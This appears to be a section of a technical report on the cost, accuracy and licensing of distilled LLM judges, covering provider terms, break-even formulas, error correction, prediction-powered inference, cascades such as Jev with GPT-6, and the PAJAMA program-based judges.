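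### What the providers' terms allow

A teacher's verdicts also come with contractual limits. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement assigns ownership of a model's output to the customer but forbids using that output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI's service terms, updated in November 2026, still refer to this agreement.

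An earlier version of the terms shows what the exception probably covers. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) allowed customers to train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they didn't distribute the models or offer them commercially to third parties. A judge that returns pass or fail and is used only inside the company fits this description well, but one that writes long rationales is harder to classify. Publishing the judge's weights or selling access to it would fall outside the exception, and the developer would then have to argue that the judge doesn't compete with OpenAI's products.

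Google's terms for the Gemini API also forbid using the service to develop models that compete with it. Anthropic's commercial terms have barred customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models without approval. Neither rule makes clear whether an internal judge counts as competing. A judge that only checks a company's customer-service replies is hard to call a competitor to Gemini or Claude. The risk of a breach is greater if the judge supplies rewards for training a general chatbot, because the teacher's verdicts then indirectly help build a competitor.

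Providers watch for this use. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek. They included rubric-based grading tasks, which made Claude serve as a reward model for reinforcement learning, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

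Anthropic calls distillation in general a legitimate method and objects to these campaigns because they broke its terms and regional restrictions. But some of the warning signs it lists, such as many repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability, also describe an ordinary labelling run. JudgeLM's training data required about 200,000 GPT-4 verdicts, more than the whole DeepSeek campaign. An honest developer would not need hundreds of coordinated accounts, but should still get the provider's written approval before labelling at this scale. Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation. It says these won't affect legitimate customers, but if its systems misclassified a labelling run, the resulting training data could be worse.

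Using an open teacher avoids the API terms, but its own licence still applies, and so do the licences of the data sets that supply the items to be judged. Cruz Filho and colleagues sorted their training prompts by licence and found that 75,112, from 15 sources, allowed commercial use, while 22,332, from four sources, did not. They trained one version of each student on the first group and another on both groups, with the same teacher and settings, so any difference in the scores shows the effect of the licence restriction.

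## What a distilled judge saves and what its errors cost

Developers who distil a judge pay most of the bill before its first verdict. They buy the teacher's labels, train the student and pay people to check it, then recover the money a fraction of a cent at a time. The number of verdicts they need to break even is

N = (L + T + H) / (c − s)

where L, T and H are the costs of labels, training and human checking, c is the price of a verdict from the teacher and s the cost of one from the student.

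### The break-even point for How2Judge

Grading How2Bench once takes 7,000 verdicts and costs about $15 with GPT-5, or 0.21 cents per verdict. At that price, one verdict for each of How2Judge's 73,000 training labels would cost about $156, as much as ten runs of the benchmark. The actual cost was probably higher because GPT-5 judged every example twice. If 73,000 examples remained after filtering, it gave at least 146,000 verdicts, which would cost at least $313.

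Suppose training costs another $100 and the student grades the benchmark for $1. Each run then saves $14, which recovers the cost of labels and training after 18 runs. Including the $3,600 cost of the 200 human-labelled items raises the break-even point to 275 runs, or nearly two million verdicts.

The right figure depends on whether the developers would have bought the human labels anyway. Chang and colleagues also used their human labels to compare GPT-5 with four other frontier models, and anyone who relies on GPT-5 as a judge needs a similar check. If a company already has human labels, the student adds only the cost of GPT-5's labels and the training.

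Few teams run one benchmark 275 times, but reinforcement learning uses verdicts much faster. Each of Chang and colleagues' training runs had 1,000 steps with 32 verdicts per step. Getting those verdicts from GPT-5 would cost about $69 per run, so avoiding that cost in two or three runs would cover the $156 spent on labels. However, the judge's preference for longer answers did the most damage in reinforcement learning.

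A distilled judge also has to break even before developers retrain it for newer generators, because they then pay for labels and training again.

### Cheaper calls to the teacher

If the student costs almost nothing to run, the savings cover the cost of its training labels after about as many verdicts as there are labels, whatever the teacher's price. A cheaper teacher reduces the cost of the labels and the saving per verdict by the same proportion. But the costs of training and human checking stay the same, so it takes more verdicts to break even.

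Prompt caching is one way to lower the price. A judge's prompt usually contains a long, fixed block of instructions, criteria and examples, plus a short item to grade. If the fixed block comes first, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less for those tokens. The prompts must be identical from the first token, and on Azure OpenAI the identical part must be at least 1,024 tokens long.

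Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* (October 2026) describes judges whose prompts placed the item before the criteria, so the criteria could not be cached. Moving the item to the end raised the cached share of prompt tokens from under 1% to about 70%. The scores stayed the same in all 38 comparisons, but that is a small test given how sensitive judges can be to prompt order.

Cached input tokens cost 50% to 90% less, so caching 70% of the input cuts the input bill by 35% to 63%. Output costs four to six times as much per token as input, and caching doesn't affect it. The table is based on the assumption that input makes up three quarters of GPT-5's $15 bill, and on the earlier assumptions about the student.

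| Price of cached input | Cost of one run with GPT-5 | Break-even, labels and training | Break-even, human checking included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No caching | $15.00 | 18 runs | 275 runs |
| 50% off | $11.06 | 21 runs | 379 runs |
| 90% off | $7.91 | 26 runs | 547 runs |

Judges with several criteria can also apply them all in one call. Microsoft reports that combining five or six rubrics cut input tokens by 61% to 71%. If input is again three quarters of the bill and the output stays the same, the total falls by about half. Rao and Callison-Burch measured a similar saving with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. It cost 29 times as much as Jev when it judged one criterion at a time and 16 times as much when it read the whole rubric at once. How2Judge's task has only one criterion, so combining wouldn't help there.

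In the formula, c should be the price of the cheapest judge that is good enough, which may not be the teacher. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026), who work for the evaluation-tool vendor Composo AI, tested ways to improve a judge without training it. For each example, the judge scored four answers from 1 to 10 and was correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three. GPT-5.4 was correct on 71.7% of examples with one score per answer and 81.5% with the average of eight. GPT-5.4 mini also reached 81.5%, at about a quarter of the cost, with eight scores and a one-sentence criterion suited to the type of question.

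Much of the gain from averaging may come from breaking ties, which counted as errors. Averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 cut ties from 20.4% of examples to 4.5%. If the API returns token probabilities, using them to compute a weighted average score might reduce ties as much with a single call.

Repeated scoring is also wasteful if every answer gets the same number of calls. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) show that the number of calls should be proportional to the variance of an answer's scores. Suppose one answer's scores have a variance of 4, another's have a variance of 1, and the budget is ten calls. Giving each answer five calls leaves their averages with variances of 0.8 and 0.2. Giving the first answer eight calls and the second two makes both variances 0.5. An equal split would need sixteen calls to get both that low. The variances aren't known in advance,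 so the method scores every answer a few times first, then keeps choosing the answer whose average is least certain. In the paper's experiments, it matched the worst-case error of the best practical alternatives with almost half the calls. The method reduces only random error, not bias.

### What wrong verdicts do to a comparison

A judge's mistakes make generators look more alike than they are. Let p be the share of a generator's answers that are really good, a the share of good answers that the judge passes, and b the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge passes a·p good answers and (1 − b)·(1 − p) bad ones, so the pass rate it reports is

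r = a·p + (1 − b)·(1 − p) = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1)·p

For two generators, the constant 1 − b cancels out:

r₁ − r₂ = (a + b − 1)·(p₁ − p₂)

On the 200 human-labelled items, How2Judge passed 81.4% of the good instructions (a) and failed 79.6% of the bad ones (b), so a + b − 1 is 0.61. If two generators have true pass rates of 60% and 50%, How2Judge will measure them at about 57.0% and 50.9%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 6.1. GPT-5's rates were 82.4% and 83.7%, so it would measure a gap of 6.6 points.

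By this measure the student is only slightly worse than its teacher. The number of items needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap's apparent size, so How2Judge needs (0.66 / 0.61)², or about 1.17, times as many items as GPT-5. Grading 17% more items with a cheap student costs very little, although the generators also have to answer the extra items.

Developers can reverse the shrinkage if they know a and b:

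p = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. How2Judge gave GPT-5 a pass rate of 68.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1%. The corrected rates are about 78%, 72% and 59%, so GPT-5's lead over Claude grows from 3.7 points to about six.

These figures are imprecise. With only 200 labelled items, the 95% interval for a + b − 1 runs from about 0.50 to 0.72. A reported gap of 6.1 points could therefore mean a true gap of 8.5 to 12.2 points, and sampling error in the reported gap widens that range further.

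More seriously, the correction assumes the same error rates for every generator. Suppose two generators both have a true pass rate of 60%, but the judge catches 79.6% of the first one's mistakes and only 69.6% of the second's, which are harder to spot. The judge reports pass rates of 57.0% and 61.0%, which the correction changes to 60.0% and 66.6%. The judge's uneven errors create a false gap of four points, and the correction widens it to nearly seven.

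This is likely in practice. How2Judge passes longer instructions more readily, Singh and colleagues found that judges did worse on answers from stronger generators, and a judge may favour models related to its teacher. Developers can detect this only by having people label answers from each generator separately.

### Prediction-powered inference

Once there are human labels for a generator, prediction-powered inference combines them with the judge's verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In its simplest form, the estimate is the judge's pass rate on all the answers plus the average difference between people and judge on the labelled ones:

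estimate = (judge's pass rate on all answers) + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 57% of 7,000 answers. On a random 200 of them, it passes 110 and people pass 118, which is four percentage points more, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 61%. This works even if the judge is biased toward the generator, because the bias can be measured on the labelled answers. Those answers have to be a random sample of that generator's answers.

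A refined version multiplies both of the judge's pass rates by a weight, so that a poor judge has less influence. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, and the judge has graded many more answers than people have, the best weight reduces the number of human labels needed to

n · (1 − ρ²)

where n is the number needed without a judge. On the 200 items, ρ is 0.61 for How2Judge and 0.66 for GPT-5. To match the precision of 200 human labels, a developer would need about 126 with How2Judge and 113 with GPT-5.

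Chang and colleagues' labels cost $18 each, so the 13 extra labels cost about $230, while GPT-5 would grade the whole benchmark for $15. If people have to label answers from every generator, the student saves money only if it is almost exactly as accurate as its teacher. The 200 items are too few to measure the difference in accuracy between them well, but at these prices even two extra labels per generator would cost more than the student saves.

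Better judges help less than one might hope. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. An example shows where the limit comes from. Let the generator be wrong on a share e of items, and let the judge give the wrong verdict on the same share. When e is small, the judge is most useful if it catches every bad answer and makes all its mistakes by failing good ones. Then

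ρ² = (1 − 2e) / (2·(1 − e))

With e = 0.1, ρ² is 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. The saving approaches its maximum of 50% as e approaches zero.

How2Judge agrees with people on 80.5% of items, and GPT-5's corrected pass rate is about 78%. A generator slightly better than GPT-5 would put How2Judge under this limit. Judges are therefore least useful for measuring the newest and strongest models, for which reliable labels are also the most expensive.

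### Cascades

A cascade uses the student where it is likely to be right and pays for a stronger judge only on the remaining items. If it escalates a share e of them, the average cost per verdict is

s + e·c

It is cheaper than the stronger judge alone whenever s is less than (1 − e)·c. Escalated items get the stronger judge's own verdict, so the two systems differ in accuracy only on the items that the student keeps:

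accuracy of cascade − accuracy of stronger judge = (1 − e)·(S − J)

S is the student's accuracy on the items it keeps, and J is the stronger judge's accuracy on those same items. A cascade can therefore be more accurate than its stronger judge only if S is greater than J.

Huang and colleagues tested an early version, CascadedEval, in 2024. They measured a student's uncertainty as the average entropy of its token probabilities over its output. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one token. They then subtracted the same measure for the student's base model, to isolate the confidence that judge training had added. GPT-4 re-judged the half of the items on which the student was less confident by this measure.

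| Judge | SALAD-Bench | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 98.75% | 84.24% | 75.78% | 56.90% | 78.92% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.81% | 82.39% | 68.17% | 45.33% | 69.68% |
| JudgeLM-7B, then GPT-4 | 96.35% | 84.53% | 75.08% | 54.09% | 77.51% |
| Auto-J-13B | 72.76% | 77.79% | 72.17% | 53.59% | 69.08% |
| Auto-J-13B, then GPT-4 | 93.85% | 81.07% | 76.27% | 57.69% | 77.22% |

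Huang and colleagues describe this as accuracy on par with GPT-4 at half the API cost. The cascades averaged 1.4 and 1.7 points below GPT-4, but they closed about 85% and 83% of the gap between the student and GPT-4. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would be expected to close 50%.

Subtracting the base model's entropy made little difference. On the half of PandaLM's test where JudgeLM was most confident, it was right 79.76% of the time with the subtraction and 77.96% without it. On SALAD-Bench, the result was better without the subtraction, at 95.10% compared with 91.56%. The subtraction also requires running a second model on every item, so it may not be worth the extra computation.

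Escalation works badly when the confidence signal is weak. Lail and Markham used the spread of GPT-5.4 mini's repeated scores to decide which answers to send to the full model. The spread predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.60, meaning that a randomly chosen error had a wider spread than a randomly chosen correct verdict about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Combining repeated scores with the one-sentence criterion did better than all three forms of escalation they tried at comparable cost.

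### Jev as the first judge

Jev is better suited to this role because it returns a probability for every possible verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compared it with 16 other judges and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the main reference. GPT-6 was the most expensive judge tested, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.1 points higher overall at half the price. A thousand verdicts cost $12.18 with GPT-6 and $0.044 with Jev, or 0.36% as much. Jev's median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6.

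| Task | Jev | GPT-6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Checking answers against evidence (HaluEval) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Comparing final answers with a reference | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Hard questions of correctness (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| Wrong answer more elaborately written (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 90.1% |

Jev stays within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict is evident from the text, but falls further behind when reaching it requires reasoning. On logic puzzles, Jev was right 68.4% of the time and GPT-6 was right 95.9% of the time.

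In the cascade, Jev judges each pair in both orders, and the system averages the two probabilities. If the average for the more probable answer reaches a threshold, the system keeps Jev's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 decides. The first two rows of the table below use a threshold of 0.9, which the researchers fixed before looking at these results. The last two rows come from a live test on new data, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

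| Pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, correctness (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

On the first two sets combined, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 and cost 41% as much. On JudgeBench alone, it kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy but cut the cost by only a third. The cascade saves less on tasks where Jev has to pass more cases to GPT-6.

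Escalated pairs also take longer, because they wait for both judges. In a live run on 510 pairs, the combined system took a median of 0.27 seconds per pair, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone, but the slowest 5% of pairs took over four seconds with either system.

Choosing the threshold requires labelled examples from the task itself. The researchers looked for the lowest threshold at which the cascade would lose no more than two points to GPT-6. Using the measured loss on a small sample was unreliable, and in 40% to 50% of simulations the true loss was larger than two points. A stricter rule uses the pessimistic end of the estimate:

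d − 1.645 · σ / √n ≥ −0.02

Here d is the average difference in correctness between the cascade and GPT-6 on n labelled items, and σ is the standard deviation of the per-item differences. If the only difference is that the cascade misses two of 100 items that GPT-6 gets right, d is −0.02. That alone would be just acceptable, but the left side is −0.043, so the rule requires a higher threshold. With about 100 labels, the rule cut the failure rate to about 5%.

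The sample also has to resemble the comparisons the judge will actually make. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, a threshold of 0.7 passed on a sample that contained only 32 JudgeBench pairs, then lost 4.8 points on the rest.

If developers can put a price w on a wrong verdict, they can set the threshold directly. Escalating an item is worthwhile when

w · (t − q) > c

where q and t are the chances that the first judge and the stronger one are right. On the pairs and answers where Jev's confidence was below 0.9, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and Jev 67.7%. At 1.2 cents per call, escalating these items pays off on average if a wrong verdict costs more than about 17 cents.

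Nobody outside TypeSafe knows whether Jev is a distilled judge, because the company hasn't published the training data. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions", which could use a teacher's verdicts, human labels or known answers. Perplexity's Decider is an open competitor to Jev. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, about 530,000 of its 626,000 training examples come from a collection of existing data sets, and its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label synthetic ones. The Decider is therefore at least partly distilled, though Perplexity doesn't say how many examples are synthetic.

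### When the student is confidently wrong

A cascade cannot correct a mistake the first judge makes with high confidence, because it never sends the item to the stronger judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, such mistakes were rare on ordinary preferences. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs, 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs, and 7.9% of RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate.

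Jev's confidence scores didn't help identify its errors when it checked general chatbot responses for made-up facts without a reference. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 53.5% of the responses, barely better than guessing, but its average confidence was 0.91. The confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.498, so no threshold could separate wrong verdicts from correct ones. A stronger judge wouldn't have helped much, since GPT-5.4's verdicts matched 56.0% of the labels with an average confidence of 0.96.

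Rao and Callison-Burch found that inexpensive LLM judges often repeat Jev's most confident errors. They took Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with graded levels and checked three inexpensive judges' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of these may not be real errors, because where several people had rated an item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about.

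Shared errors limit how much a cascade can improve on a single judge. In the study's main test, with thresholds chosen on separate data, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points on average, and the cascade was worse on six of nine data sets. But on seven of the nine, a cascade matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost.

The problem is probably worse when the stronger judge is also the student's teacher. How2Judge and GPT-5 were both wrong on the same 27 of the 200 human-labelled items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would get only 173 right, or 86.5%, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5 alone. On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-6 correctly judged 60 of the 75 items that Jev got wrong. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but developers who distil a judge should consider escalating to another vendor's model, or to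 a person, instead of the teacher.

They should also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts, since nothing else in the system will reveal these errors. The sample can't be tiny, because finding no mistakes in 100 verdicts only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%.

### PAJAMA: distilling a judge into programs

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, avoid training a student altogether. In their system, PAJAMA, an LLM writes short Python programs that do the judging. One program, for example, scores an answer's coherence by comparing the words in its different parts, and deducts points for contradictions or a text that breaks off. PAJAMA has three parts:

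1. Writing the programs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs for each data set, guided by ten rubrics that code can express and a few examples. The system discards programs that are too similar to earlier ones.
2. Combining their votes. Each program scores both answers and votes for the higher one, or abstains if the scores are close. The researchers used 500 labelled examples to set each program's margin for abstaining and to keep only the best programs, fewer than twenty in the end. A statistical model then estimates how reliable each program is from how often it agrees with the others, and weights its vote accordingly.
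3. Escalating doubtful cases. If the programs abstain or the weighted vote is close, an LLM decides.

Without the third part, the programs averaged 78.1% accuracy on five data sets. OLMo 2 13B, an open model without judge training, was about as accurate, but the programs ran 47 times faster. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 85.7%. When the programs passed doubtful cases to OLMo 2 7B, the combination was 5.0 points more accurate than that model alone and 2.9 times faster.

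Two of the five data sets come from JudgeLM and Prometheus. The programs did especially well on the Prometheus data, where eight of them reached 88.8%, perhaps because programs can easily detect the flaws in its made-to-order answers.

The reported 50-fold saving comes from a different experiment, in which the programs labelled 20,000 pairs of answers for training a reward model. Writing the programs cost $7.21, compared with $363.97 for GPT-4's labels. At 1.8 cents per GPT-4 verdict, the programs become cheaper after about 400 verdicts. But GPT-4 is old and expensive. At GPT-5's price of 0.21 cents per How2Bench verdict, 20,000 labels would cost about $43, six times as much as the programs, and the break-even point would be about 3,400 verdicts, still far fewer than the 73,000 labels used to train How2Judge. Neither break-even point accounts for the 500 labelled examples, which could easily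 cost more than everything else.

On RewardBench, the reward model trained on the programs' labels scored 55.8% and the one trained on GPT-4's labels scored 52.2%. A second pair of models, trained on JudgeLM's data, scored 61.6% and 57.5%. Huang, Qiu and Sala conclude that the programs' labels are the better training signal, but random guessing would score about 50%, so all four models were weak. On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the models trained on GPT-4's labels did better both times, by 5.0 and 7.5 points.

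Programs have a clear advantage over a neural student because developers can read them. They also score each answer separately, so swapping the answers never changes the verdict. But formatting misled them more easily, and adding features such as headings or emojis to one answer changed 23% of their verdicts. This fell to 14% after the coding agent Claude Code removed the programs' bonuses for lists and headings. The edit was only a partial success, because the answer with added formatting then won 53% of the time, up from 49%.
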